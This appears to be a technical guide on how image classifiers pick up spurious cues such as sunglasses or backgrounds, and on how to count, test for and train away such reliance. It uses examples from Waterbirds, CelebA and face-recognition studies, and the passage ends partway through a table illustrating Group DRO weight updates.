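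Their explanation is that a large network can fit all the training images in several ways, and that training favours those that require less memorising. In the earlier smile example, a network that uses the sunglasses has about 5 photos in 100 left to memorise, and one that uses the mouth has about 15. In Waterbirds, a network that uses the background has only 240 of the 4,795 birds left to memorise.

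To test this explanation, Sagawa and colleagues made an artificial data set of 3,000 examples, 90% of which had a cue that matched the label. The largest models were wrong about 55% of the time on the worst group, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. When the researchers replaced the cue with noise, large models were no longer worse than small ones. This is good evidence that the cue caused the errors, although the models were much simpler than the networks used for photos.

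*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) looked for memorised exceptions inside a network trained on Waterbirds. The network correctly classified 47.8% of landbirds on water in training and 35.7% in testing. For waterbirds on land, it classified 69.6% and 57.0% correctly, while training and test accuracy were nearly equal for the two common groups. The researchers then switched off up to three of the neurons (here, whole pattern detectors) that most influenced a group's loss. This changed training accuracy by at most 2.15 percentage points for the common groups, but by up to 11.96 points for a rare group. Test accuracy on the rare groups stayed relatively stable, as one would expect if those neurons held information about particular training images.

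The change of 11.96 points amounts to only 22 of the 184 landbirds on water. The network was also wrong about more than half of those landbirds in training, so most of its errors on them came from relying on the background. Memorising explains at most the further 12-point drop in accuracy between training and testing.

A count also predicts little about how well a classifier will do on each group. On Waterbirds, the network in You and colleagues' study had a worst-group accuracy of 35.7%, while Chakraborty and colleagues' standard network reached 76.8%. Both used ResNet-50 and images with the same link between bird and background. A lopsided count is a reason to test the finished classifier on each group, but it can't replace that test.

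### When the network learns the class-defining feature as well

The work on retraining the final layer showed that networks trained on Waterbirds learn a good deal about birds. But a network will base its answers on the birds only if the bird features offer some advantage over the background during training.

One way to give them that advantage is to add more exceptions. In the artificial data of Sagawa and colleagues, large models did harm only when the matching groups were big enough and the cue was informative enough compared with the class-defining features. With groups of equal size, large models did better on the worst group than any small model. Making the cue noisier also helped. So for the smile classifier, the number of exceptions and the sharpness of the mouths are both worth checking.

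The size of the collection can matter too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a problem of writing the labels down in as few bits as possible. The total length has two parts, a description of the rule and a correction for each photo that the rule doesn't predict perfectly. With $L$ for the length of the rule, $D$ for the average correction per photo and $N$ for the number of photos, the total is $L + N \cdot D$. A simple rule is cheapest for a small collection. A more complicated but more accurate one becomes cheaper once

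$$N > \frac{L_{\text{mouth}} - L_{\text{sunglasses}}}{D_{\text{sunglasses}} - D_{\text{mouth}}}$$

Suppose sunglasses predict the label correctly 95% of the time, so that encoding the labels takes another 0.286 bits per photo, and a very good mouth detector is right 99% of the time, which reduces this to 0.081 bits. If the mouth detector takes 10,000 more bits to describe (an invented figure), it gives a shorter total description above roughly 49,000 photos. A backbone that already has features for mouths should lower that number, since less of the detector is left to describe.

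More photos don't help if the mouth is the less accurate cue, as in the example with blurred faces. They can even do harm. Marty and colleagues point out that with enough data the shortest description may use everything in the image, including signs of where it comes from. A smile classifier might learn to recognise beaches and airports and treat sunglasses differently in each, then fail on photos from a ski resort. The researchers tested the theory on handwritten digits, with colour as the easy cue and a set of small watermarks as the complicated one. As the training data grew, neural networks switched features in the order the theory predicts. The theory is harder to apply to real photos, because nobody knows how many bits it takes to describe a mouth detector.

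### Variation that only one class shows

The obvious response to a missing property is to add photos that have it. This can make a classifier worse, as Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, found with CelebA. They trained a small network to tell men from women and tested it on blond men, whom it had never seen. With only non-blond men and women in the training set, it was right about 75.1% of the blond men. When the training set also included blond women, accuracy fell to 60.2%. The researchers then swapped the question and the incidental property, again testing on blond men:

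| Question | Training photos | Accuracy on blond men |
|---|---|---|
| Man or woman? | Non-blond men and non-blond women | 75.1% (±3.1) |
| Man or woman? | The same groups and blond women | 60.2% (±7.3) |
| Blond or not? | Blond women and non-blond women | 68.2% (±3.3) |
| Blond or not? | The same groups and non-blond men | 49.8% (±3.8) |

A hair classifier trained on no photos of men was thus better at recognising blond men than one trained on many photos of men, none of them blond. The second classifier did no better than chance. The size of the training set can't explain this, because the protocol replaces some of the old photos with photos of the new group, keeping the total number and the balance of the two classes the same.

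If nobody in the training photos is blond, the feature for blond hair is absent and its weight stays roughly where it started, so hair colour has little effect on the answer. If the photos include blond women but no blond men, every photo with blond hair is labelled "woman". Each of these photos pushes the weight towards "woman", and no photo pushes it back. The network could already classify these women by their faces, but using their hair colour as well reduces the remaining loss, so the network learns to use hair colour to tell the classes apart.

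Dasgupta and colleagues describe this as a difference between two ways of generalising. A learner that learns a rule would ignore hair colour, because the women have both colours. A learner that compares new cases with remembered examples uses all their features, so a blond man resembles both the blond women and the other men. The researchers measure this tendency by subtracting the accuracy after partial exposure (with the blond women) from the accuracy without any exposure. Across six pairs of CelebA properties and networks of many sizes, partial exposure never led to significantly better accuracy than no exposure. The loss was greater when the incidental property was easier to learn than the class, but there was some loss even when both were equally easy. Unlike the memorising that Sagawa and colleagues studied, the loss didn't depend on the size of the network, so choosing a smaller one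 doesn't prevent it.

A single correlation figure would not reveal the problem. When half the women and none of the men are blond, the correlation between gender and hair colour is 0.58. It is also 0.58 when 82.5% of one class and 25% of the other have the property, but with those proportions the networks did about as well as without any exposure. This is not very surprising, since a quarter of the second class now has the combination being tested. In a table of counts, a developer can therefore look for empty groups, which are worse than lopsided proportions where every group has a fair number of photos.

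Empty groups also occur in real collections. In *Out of Spuriousity*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) trained a skin cancer classifier on 20,394 photos from the ISIC archive. Coloured patches were stuck to the skin beside the spot in 8,349 of the 17,881 harmless cases and in none of the 2,513 cancers, which almost exactly matches the proportions of partial exposure. When the researchers added patches to test photos of cancers, a network with standard training recognised only 34.4% of them, although it classified 86.9% of all test photos correctly.

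The smile classifier needs photos with sunglasses in both classes or in neither. If a developer has no photos with sunglasses and adds a thousand of smiling holidaymakers wearing them, the training images will tie sunglasses to smiling, which the added photos were supposed to prevent.

### What the counts leave out

A developer can only count properties that have labels, but networks also pick up unlabelled ones. Le and colleagues trained a network on CelebA to recognise blond hair and plotted its embeddings. Among the people who weren't blond, those with beards and those who were young formed separate clusters, even though the training used no labels for beards or age. The plot left out people with more than one of the chosen properties, which makes the clusters look cleaner than they are. Still, the plot suggests that a network may sort images by any visible property that goes with the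 class, labelled or not.

Several cues can also act together. Le and colleagues measured their hair classifier's accuracy on the rarest group for each of several properties. Accuracy was 48.5% for blond men and 42.3% for blond people with beards, compared with 79.0% for people with heavy make-up who weren't blond and 88.2% in the rarest group for age. Beards and gender overlap so much that we can't tell from these figures which one the network used. The make-up result may not apply to the standard training set, because make-up was a much better sign of blond hair in the researchers' training images than it normally would be. By their count, only 2.1% of those images showed women who weren't blond, compared with 44% in the standard set.

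Counting each property separately can hide the group on which a classifier does worst. In UrbanCars, a set of composite images, city cars usually appear with a city background and a city object, and country cars with country ones. According to Chakraborty and colleagues, a standard network's accuracy was 8.2 points below its average when only the background was unusual, 14.2 points below when only the object was, and 69 points below when both were. When only one cue was unusual, the other still pointed to the right class, but when both were, the network had to rely on the car itself and had not learned enough about cars to do so.

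To find such cases, a developer has to count combinations, and these multiply quickly. With two classes, two properties make 8 groups and ten make 2,048, which leaves an average of about 79 CelebA images per group. All 40 labels would make over a trillion groups, nearly all of them empty. In practice, the developer has to choose a few combinations that seem likely to occur in use, such as sunglasses with a hat.

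Some objects make a classifier predict a class even when the image shows nothing of that class. *Spurious Features Everywhere* searched the 1,000 classes of ImageNet for such objects and found 322 spurious features in 233 classes. Classifiers label a photo of a bird feeder "hummingbird" when there is no bird in it, and even when there are bees on the feeder, although "bee" is its own class. They also label graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala".

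Someone counting objects could easily overlook the feeder, even if it were labelled, because it is clearly visible in only about 15% of the hummingbird photos. But the hummingbird feeder appears in no other class, so its presence is very strong evidence for the hummingbird label. Counts therefore need to include both the share of the class's images that show the object and the share of the object's images that belong to the class. Accuracy on ordinary test images doesn't reveal the error either, because they contain hardly any feeders without hummingbirds.

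The study includes a test set of 75 photos for each of 100 such features, none of them showing the class itself. The set contains only photos that at least two of four networks had got wrong, so it shows that the errors exist, but not how common they are. A network's score is the share of pairs in which it gives the class a higher probability for a real photo of the class than for a photo with only the object. One large network trained on ImageNet alone scored 80%. The same design scored 91% after first learning from a larger version of ImageNet in which some of the objects, including bird feeders, have their own classes. Labelling an accessory therefore seems to help the classifier, though some features still had a strong effect, such as the US flag for "flagpole".

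Cues that people can't see are the hardest to count. Cameras and image software leave faint traces in the pixels, for example from JPEG compression, which shrinks files by discarding fine detail. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) found in *Invisible Shortcuts* that these traces are linked to what the images show. In LAION, a huge collection of captioned images from the web, photos of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photos of plots of land. A smile collection could easily have a similar link if the smiling photos came from phones and the unsmiling ones from a passport booth.

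To find out whether networks use such links, the researchers recompressed ImageNet's training images with 22 settings. They assigned one setting to each class and varied how often images in that class received the assigned setting. The stronger the link, the more an image's compression interfered with recognising its content. Accuracy on the original test images fell noticeably only when the link was strong. Accuracy rose on test images that had the same link as the training images, so a held-out set from the same source would have made the classifier look better. The networks also became more sensitive to traces that the researchers had not manipulated, such as those left by resizing and by the make of camera.

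Again, whether the network keeps the camera traces depends on how strongly they are linked to a class. In a network trained on the original ImageNet, where the link is weak, the early layers picked up the traces and the deeper layers gradually dropped them. When the link was strong, the traces remained in the deeper layers. Backbones that learn without labels, such as the DINO family, are less sensitive to camera traces but still affected by them.

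Developers can count camera settings like any other property if the image files still record them. Many files don't. Only about 40 million images in the two-billion-image version of LAION had this information. For the rest, the best substitute is each photo's source, and a table of classes by source is worth making even when every visible accessory looks evenly spread across classes.

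## Testing whether a trained classifier relies on accessories

Once a classifier is trained, a developer can measure how accessories affect its predictions instead of guessing from counts. The simplest test requires only test photos labelled with both class and accessory. More informative tests require either pairs of photos that differ only in the accessory or access to the classifier's internal calculations.

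### Accuracy by group

Suppose a developer holds out 1,000 photos from the smile collection, half of them of smiling people, with sunglasses and smiling linked as they were in training. Only 25 photos show a smiling person without sunglasses, and another 25 show an unsmiling person with them. As in the two-cue example, a classifier that follows the sunglasses scores 95% overall but gets all 50 exceptions wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. A classifier that uses only the mouth scores about 85% on both measures. The developer needs both measures, because overall accuracy alone favours the classifier that follows the sunglasses, and worst-group accuracy alone doesn't show that ignoring them lowers overall accuracy by about 10 points.

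The worst group is often also the smallest, which makes its accuracy the least certain. If a classifier is right on a share $\hat p$ of $n$ photos, the 95% interval for its true accuracy is roughly

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

CelebA's test set has 180 photos of blond men, so a measured accuracy of 50% on them could be off by about 7 points either way. Chakraborty and colleagues measured 41.1% for their standard network, whose true accuracy could therefore be anywhere from about 34% to 48%. With 25 photos, the margin at 50% is about 20 points. Reducing it to 2 points takes about 2,400 photos, more than the number of photos of blond men in CelebA's training set.

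This formula fails when a classifier makes no errors, because the margin shrinks to zero however few photos there are. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, used the Wilson interval instead, which avoids the problem (with $z = 1.96$):

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

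By this formula, a classifier that gets 75 out of 75 photos right may still have a true accuracy of only 95%.

Measured worst-group accuracy also tends to be too low, because it is the lowest of several uncertain figures. If a classifier's true accuracy is 85% in each of four groups and the developer tests it on 180 photos per group, the lowest of the four results will average about 82%. The figure can instead be too high if the developer trains twenty versions and keeps the one with the best worst-group accuracy, because that version's score is probably due partly to luck. The developer then needs new photos to measure the chosen version's final accuracy.

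Even a precise figure doesn't explain why a classifier does badly on a group. Smiling people without sunglasses may mostly be photographed indoors, where the light is worse, so a classifier could fail on them because of the light even if it doesn't rely on sunglasses. To separate the two explanations, the developer has to add or remove sunglasses while keeping the light the same.

### Matched pairs and the flip rate

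A matched pair is two photos of a face that differ only in whether the accessory is present. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the classifier gives the two photos different answers. Calculating it requires no class labels, as long as the accessory can't change the correct answer.

Suppose a developer has 200 pairs of images. Adding sunglasses changes 18 answers from "not smiling" to "smiling" and 6 from "smiling" to "not smiling", so the flip rate is 24/200, or 12%. The share of "smiling" answers rises by only 6 percentage points because some of the flips cancel. With 12 flips in each direction, this share would not change at all, but sunglasses would still change the classifier's answer for 12% of the people.

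The direction of the flips also hints at their cause. Most should go towards "smiling" if the classifier uses sunglasses as a cue for smiling, but they should go both ways if the lenses merely hide something useful around the eyes. In the example, the flips split 18 to 6. A split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time if both directions were equally likely, so the sunglasses are probably a cue.

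Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, applied this approach to a smile classifier trained on CelebA and found that several properties other than the smile affected its predictions. One of their measures, score sensitivity, is the average change in the classifier's score:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f(x_i') - f(x_i)\right]$$

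Here $x_i$ is a face, $x_i'$ is the edited version and $f$ is the score for "smiling", between 0 and 1. Increases and decreases cancel in this average as well, so a value near zero does not prove that the classifier ignores the property. Averaging the absolute changes would distinguish changes that cancel from changes that are all close to zero.

Comparing scores can reveal that a classifier relies on an accessory even when removing it doesn't flip the answer. Suppose the woman whose scores for the two classes differed by 1.2 takes off her sunglasses, and the difference falls to 0.3. The probability of "smiling" drops from 77% to 57%, so the answer is still "smiling". A flip rate of zero also doesn't prove that a classifier is good, since one that calls everyone "smiling" never flips. The flip rate should therefore be reported with the accuracy.

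The most convincing pairs would be real photos of the same person holding the same expression, with and without sunglasses. A developer could take a few dozen, but Ramesh, Hooda and colleagues (2026), in *Counterface*, consider collecting real pairs at scale impractical because pose and lighting must also stay the same. Real pairs that differ only in hair dye or a beard are even harder to collect. Most researchers therefore edit the images.

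### What edited faces have revealed

Some studies let a program search for edits that change the classifier's answer. Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues (2019), in *Generative Counterfactual Introspection for Explainable Deep Learning*, did this with a classifier that sorts CelebA portraits into "young" and "old". They locked the editor's age control and let the program adjust twelve others, for properties such as hair colour, baldness and glasses. They show three women whom the classifier first called young, and in each case the edited face it called old had glasses. Glasses are much more common among CelebA's "old" faces, which may be how the classifier learned the link. However, these are only three faces, and the program changed several properties at once, so glasses alone might not have been enough. A different age model, in *Explainability Requires Interactivity*, hardly reacted to glasses.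 A search can show that some edit changes the answer for a given face, but not how often a particular edit does, which is what a flip rate measures.

*Plausible Counterfactuals* (Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser, 2020) similarly searched for small, realistic edits that would change a gender classifier's answer. The editing program repeatedly made hair blond to turn "male" into "female", and darkened it to do the reverse. The researchers then retrained the classifier without any photos of blond women. In their examples, the probability of "male" afterwards fell sharply even when the edited man's hair wasn't blond, and hair colour mattered less for the woman too. The editing program had learned from CelebA and may make a face more feminine whenever it makes the hair blond. But the program was the same in both experiments, which suggests that the classifier's training photos caused the difference.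 Deleting photos of blond women is still a poor remedy, because it leaves blond hair in only one class.

A classifier can also rely on a combination of cues. In *Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power*, Del Ser, Barredo-Arrieta and colleagues (2022) started from a photo of the actor Viggo Mortensen. The edits that moved a gender classifier furthest towards "female" added long blond hair, and many of the edited faces also had glasses or a smile. In the training photos, glasses were more common among men, but most people with glasses, blond hair and a smile were women. Testing one accessory at a time could miss a combination like this.

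Making the same edit to many photos gives firmer evidence. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported that three commercial gender classifiers were much less accurate for dark-skinned women than for other groups. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues used photos of 1,204 members of parliament from six countries to investigate why. IBM's classifier correctly identified the gender of 82.5% of the dark-skinned women, 98.5% of the light-skinned women and over 99% of the men.

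The researchers lightened the skin of the 212 dark-skinned women with two methods. One corrected the classifier's answer for 5 women and the other for 9, but even 9 corrections would close only about 4 points of the 16-point gap. Darkening the skin of the 296 light-skinned women led to 0 and 2 new errors. These counts include only corrections for the first group and only new errors for the second, but the average scores, which reflect changes in both directions, also changed little. For the more realistic lightening method, the 95% interval for the average change ran from −0.071 to −0.003 on a scale from 0 (female) to 1 (male). The interval excludes zero, so skin tone may have had a small effect, but not one that explains the gap.

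Hair length looked like a better explanation:

| Accuracy of IBM's classifier on women | Short hair | Long hair | Share with short hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark-skinned | 75% | 92% | 72% |
| Light-skinned | 90% | 99.5% | 46% |

The classifier did worse on short hair in both groups, and short hair was more common among the dark-skinned women, but this doesn't explain the whole gap in accuracy. If 46% of the dark-skinned women had had short hair, as the light-skinned women did, these figures would give 84% accuracy for the dark-skinned women and 95% for the light-skinned women, still a gap of 11 points.

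Muthukumar and colleagues then trained new classifiers on photos cropped to exclude the hair. The gap remained, at 66.3% against 80.6% in one version, and they concluded that hair length was not the cause. That conclusion is too strong, because the results show that a gap can arise without hair in the photos, but not whether IBM's classifier relies on hair.

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested hair length more directly, with generated faces. They made 1,000 sets of eight, covering every combination of two skin tones, two hair lengths and two genders. Because the faces did not belong to real people, they paid people to describe each one. After discarding ambiguous and unrealistic images, they tested two gender classifiers of their own. Both made more errors on women with shorter hair, while skin tone had no consistent effect. The two studies agree about skin tone but disagree about hair, though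 both results may be correct because they tested different classifiers. A developer guided by accuracy for each group would collect more photos of dark-skinned women, whereas one guided by the results from generated faces would collect photos of short-haired women and long-haired men of every skin colour.

### When the edit changes more than the accessory

Hair length hardly affected the errors on men in that experiment, possibly because the editor often added a beard when it lengthened a man's hair, and the beard offset the effect of the hair. The editor also tended to add earrings when it turned dark-skinned men into women. The annotators had not recorded earrings, so the analysis could not correct for them. If a classifier uses earrings to recognise women, the test would overstate its accuracy on dark-skinned women.

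Newer editors also make unintended changes. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) used a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step, and found that the model tended to remove make-up when it altered feminine features. For the smile classifier, the worst unintended change would be widening the mouth while adding sunglasses. The person in the edited photo would then be smiling, so a change in the prediction to "smiling" would be correct.

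These side effects come from the way editors learn. The generator that Balakrishnan and colleagues used turns a long list of numbers into a face. They had people rate 5,000 generated faces and worked out in which direction the numbers had to move to make the hair longer or the face more feminine. If long hair goes with femininity in the generated faces, the two directions overlap. With $n_h$ as the direction for hair and $n_g$ as the direction for gender, both of length 1, the overlap can be subtracted:

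$$v = n_h - (n_h \cdot n_g)\,n_g$$

Moving along $v$ changes the hair but not the estimated gender. Without the subtraction, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. But the subtraction works only for properties that someone has rated, and even then imperfectly, as the beards show. Denton and colleagues instead worked out the direction for each property from faces in which smiling was equally common with and without that property, so that the edit would not add a smile.

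It is also possible to discard bad edits afterwards. CounterFace, the data set that Ramesh and colleagues built, contains 11,821 pairs of generated faces and covers 20 properties, including glasses, sunglasses, scarves and hair colours. Every pair had to meet three requirements:

- Validity: the edited face has no unnatural distortions and still looks like the same person.
- Correctness: the intended property has changed.
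- Specificity: the other listed properties have not changed, apart from closely related ones.

Automatic detectors checked the pairs for distortions and changed properties. The researchers relied on careful editor settings to keep the person the same. They did not check this with a face recognition system because it would have favoured faces it could already match.

Of the 26,733 pairs that passed for validity and correctness, only 44% also passed for specificity, so most of the edits that looked successful had also changed something else. When the researchers put the rejected pairs back, the measured error rates rose for most combinations of property and demographic group, and rose sharply for facial hair and items that cover the face. Imprecise editing can therefore make a system seem to rely on an accessory more than it does.

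The checks are far from perfect. In a survey, at least one annotator agreed with the detectors on 84% of the accepted pairs, but a majority agreed on only 63%. A property that isn't on the list can also change unnoticed.

CounterFace tests face recognition, not classification. Scarves and headbands made almost no difference to most of the systems, but sunglasses often made a difference. One system, AdaFace, failed to match 48% of East Asian women after the editor added sunglasses, compared with about 1% of Black men, a gap that an average over everyone would hide. Such failures may occur more because sunglasses hide the eyes than because they act as a misleading cue. The same pairs would be suitable for testing a smile classifier if a further check confirmed that the mouth had not changed.

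### Heatmaps and automated searches

A developer with access to the classifier's weights can use a saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels that matter most for the answer, to help choose which accessories to test. The simplest kind uses the slope of the class score with respect to each pixel, much as training uses the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. A bright patch on the lenses would be a good reason to make matched pairs of images with and without sunglasses.

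A heatmap shows which part of an image a classifier responds to, but not which feature in that part. If the eye region is highlighted, the classifier may be responding to sunglasses or to the way the eyes narrow in a smile. Muthukumar and colleagues also warn that heatmaps often highlight features that contribute nothing to the decision. They used a stricter method, which looks for the smallest part of the image that would produce the same classification on its own. For women, these parts were mainly the lips, eyes and cheeks, and the lips looked pink or red, which the researchers took as a sign that the classifier relied on make-up. They had to use a simpler classifier of their own because they had no access to the internals of IBM's. Editing the lipstick would have tested their interpretation more directly.

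A method called SpRAy sorts heatmaps into clusters so that nobody has to inspect thousands of them one by one. It should work well for a cue in an unusual place, such as the metal token on the hospital X-rays, but accessories are harder. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* applied SpRAy to a classifier that detects glasses. The heatmaps blended into one another instead of forming clear clusters, and many of them highlighted the area around the glasses. The heatmaps did not show whether the classifier used the glasses themselves or something next to them, such as the eyebrows.

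The study's own method, DETECT, automates the search for edits. Its face generator has 9,088 internal settings, each controlling some visual detail. DETECT estimates which settings affect the classifier's score most, changes them one at a time, and records every change that lowers the score by more than 40%. It then uses a vision-language model, which answers written questions about images, to check whether the edit changed the glasses. If the glasses didn't change, DETECT counts the setting as spurious.

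The two glasses detectors in the study had test accuracies of 99.7% and 99.2%. For the more accurate detector, 65% of the settings that repeatedly affected the score concerned the glasses, compared with only 41% for the other. The more accurate detector also responded to eyebrow height and clothing, while the other responded to face width and lighting. These percentages depend on what counts as irrelevant. The study lists frame style as a spurious feature, although frames are part of what defines glasses. The method also looks for changes that have a large effect, which may be rare in real photos, so a developer should measure the flip rate for the changes it finds.

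Vision-language models can also serve as classifiers, and a developer can test them the same way, by asking "Is this person smiling?" about both photos in a pair. *StylisticBias* found that piercings shift such models' social judgements, which is a reason to run this test. Errors also matter when the models are used only to check the edits. For CounterFace, Ramesh and colleagues chose among three of these models for each combination of property and demographic group, because none was best for every combination. They generally required at least 80% agreement with people, on ten faces per combination. Eight correct answers out of ten are compatible with a true accuracy between 49% and 94%. For skin tone in East Asian women, the highest agreement they achieved was 46.7%. Newer models have since replaced all three, but a developer who uses one as a checker still needs to compare it with human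 judgements on the property being edited.

### Benchmarks that reward the wrong cue

Many developers rely on public benchmarks instead of making their own tests. Some of these benchmarks take their test photos from a different setting than the training photos, but this exposes a classifier's reliance on a spurious cue, such as sunglasses, only if the cue stops being useful in the new setting.

Suppose that in the two-cue example sunglasses still match the label in 90% of the photos in the new setting. A benchmark meant to expose reliance on sunglasses would then give a higher score to a classifier that follows them (90%) than to one that uses only the mouth (85%).

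Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes work by Olawale Salaudeen and Sanmi Koyejo on this problem. They call a benchmark misspecified if models that use every correlation in the training data still do well on its test data. A warning sign is "accuracy on the line", where models with higher accuracy in the original setting generally also have higher accuracy in the new one. They found this pattern in many of the image data sets in DomainBed and WILDS, two widely used benchmark collections.

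In their medical example, a model meant to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays had learned to detect chest tubes, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. If most of the collapsed lungs in a benchmark's test set already have tubes, the model does well on it but may miss undiagnosed patients.

Salaudeen and Koyejo also advise against averaging over data sets. Suppose sunglasses match the label 90% of the time in nine data sets and half the time in a tenth. The classifier that relies on sunglasses averages 86% accuracy, one point more than the classifier that uses the mouth, but it does no better than guessing on the tenth data set, the only one that tests for the problem. A developer who compares the two by this average will choose the one that relies on sunglasses.

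## Training a classifier to disregard accessories

If tests show that a classifier relies on sunglasses, a developer can change the training photos or change how the classifier learns from them. Changing the photos is more direct, and it also helps when sunglasses cause errors because too few of the training photos include them.

### Adding sunglasses to photos

*Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures how much sunglasses reduce the accuracy of software that identifies people by their faces. The software compares a new photo, the probe, with a gallery of photos of known people and returns the most similar person. A growing number of wrongful arrests have followed such searches, often with probes taken from surveillance video. The researchers took 15,088 portraits of 575 white women and 687 white men and used a commercial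 app to add dark sunglasses to a copy of each, so that the two versions differed only in the sunglasses.

For each probe photo, the researchers took the similarity to the best match of the same person and subtracted the similarity to the best match among other people. If this margin is negative, the software names the wrong person. Sunglasses lowered the margin by about 0.19 on average. Strong blur and shrinking the face to 37 by 37 pixels lowered it as much, although the researchers had chosen those levels to match. The comparison is still useful because a sharp portrait with sunglasses looks fine to a person, unlike a badly blurred one.

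Sunglasses and blur together moved the margins by about 0.37, nearly the sum of their separate effects, but errors rose by much more than the sum. One system, AdaFace, made no errors on the original portraits. It misidentified 0.5% of the women when they wore sunglasses, 0.2% when the photo was blurred, and 4.5% when both applied. For men, the figures were 0%, 0% and 1.6%. A probe can lose much of its margin before the answer changes, so combining two defects that each cause few errors can cause many more.

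The researchers then drew sunglasses on the gallery photos as well. This recovered 36–38% of the lost margin for men and 28–29% for women, without retraining. Drawing them on only one gallery photo per person recovered 10–16%. Full recovery isn't possible because the lenses still hide the eyes.

Training on more photos of people in sunglasses also helped. In a widely used training set of four million face photos, the researchers' detector found dark sunglasses in only 115,818, or about 3%. They trained new systems on half a million of these photos, swapping photos to raise the share with sunglasses from 0% to 23%. The error rate for women in sunglasses fell by 43%, and the system identified all the men correctly. When they used generated photos of people in sunglasses instead of real ones, the error rate for women fell by 57%. Average accuracy on five standard test sets fell only from 95.3%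 to 95.2%.

In face recognition, sunglasses aren't associated with any particular person, and the training data merely has too few photos of covered eyes. The smile collection has plenty of sunglasses, but nearly all of them are on smiling people, so more photos from the same source wouldn't weaken the link between sunglasses and smiling. Tian and colleagues spread their generated sunglasses evenly over all the people in the set, which may be why these worked better than the real ones. A smile classifier needs sunglasses spread evenly over smiling and unsmiling faces, because it learns to treat variation found in only one class as a sign of that class, as happened with the blond women in CelebA.

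To break the link between sunglasses and smiling, the developer has to make the share of people in sunglasses equal in both classes. Suppose the collection has 500 smiling people, 475 of them in sunglasses, and 500 unsmiling people, 25 of them in sunglasses. If the developer draws sunglasses on a random half of the bare faces in each class, about 12 smiling and 238 unsmiling bare faces remain, so 95% of bare faces are still unsmiling. Drawing sunglasses on 450 of the 475 bare unsmiling faces instead, for example, would make the shares equal.

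Nearly all the unsmiling people would now have drawn sunglasses and all the smiling people real ones, so a network might learn to tell the two kinds of sunglasses apart. Drawing over the real sunglasses as well would be safer. The developer could also remove sunglasses from smiling people, but the editor would then have to invent their eyes.

### Generating the missing groups

The developer can also keep the accessory and change the class. Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, do this with a diffusion model. For Waterbirds, they turn a landbird in a forest into a waterbird in the same forest:

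1. Train a classifier in the standard way and pick the photos with the lowest loss, most of which belong to the common groups.
2. Let a segmentation program mark the part that defines the class, here the bird.
3. Have the diffusion model repaint only that part as the other class, guided by a code it has learned from 20 to 40 example photos.
4. Discard failed edits. The standard classifier must give the old class less probability than it usually does, and the repainted part must have contributed to the change.
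5. Retrain on the original and generated photos together.

For the smile classifier, this would mean repainting the mouth of a smiling person in sunglasses so that they no longer smile. The sunglasses are real, which avoids the problem of drawn lenses. Smiles should also be painted onto unsmiling faces, so that repainted mouths appear in both classes.

Without the fourth step, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 81.7% instead of 85.8%. Many failures involved bald people and people in hats, whose hair the segmentation program could not find. In a collection of cat and dog photos, the filter removed 299 of 400 photos in which the model should have turned a dog into a cat, often because the dog was tiny or missing.

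On Waterbirds, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 74.6% to 93.0%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 42.2% to 85.8%, but average accuracy fell from 96.0% to 87.3%. CelebA's test set has 19,962 photos, and 180 of them show blond men. The retrained classifier therefore classified about 80 more photos of blond men correctly but misclassified roughly 1,800 more of the other photos. That may be a good trade if mistakes about blond men are serious, but it is hard to justify for sorting a photo library.

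Swapping backgrounds is simpler, because the program only has to cut out the object and paste it onto another background. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* tried this with nine broad classes from ImageNet. With its final layer trained on ordinary photos, a network classified 92% of objects correctly against black but only 86% against random backgrounds, so the backgrounds were misleading it. Training the final layer on photos with random backgrounds improved both figures. Adding ordinary photos to the training set kept most of the accuracy on ordinary photos, with a small loss because their backgrounds help to predict the class.

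Cutting and pasting works less well when the cue is not a separate object. Yazdan Parast and colleagues compare their method with DaC, an earlier one that combines parts of different training images. DaC's accuracy in the worst group was 92.3% on Waterbirds but only 81.9% on CelebA, where the cue is gender. Sunglasses are a separate object, but cutting them out leaves a hole in the face.

### Giving the worst group more weight

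If the rare photos exist but are too few to influence standard training, the developer can make them count for more. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, replaces the average loss over all photos with the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $L_g$ for the average loss in group $g$. Training only on whichever group is currently worst would make the network jump back and forth, so the usual algorithm gives every group a weight $w_g$ and updates it at each step:

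$$w_g \leftarrow \frac{w_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h w_h\, e^{\eta L_h}}$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how fast the weights move. The network then takes a training step on the weighted loss $\sum_g w_g L_g$. With equal starting weights and a step size of 1, one update looks like this:

| Group | Loss | Old weight | Old weight × *e*^loss | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, with sunglasses | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
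| Smiling, without | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Not smiling, without | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
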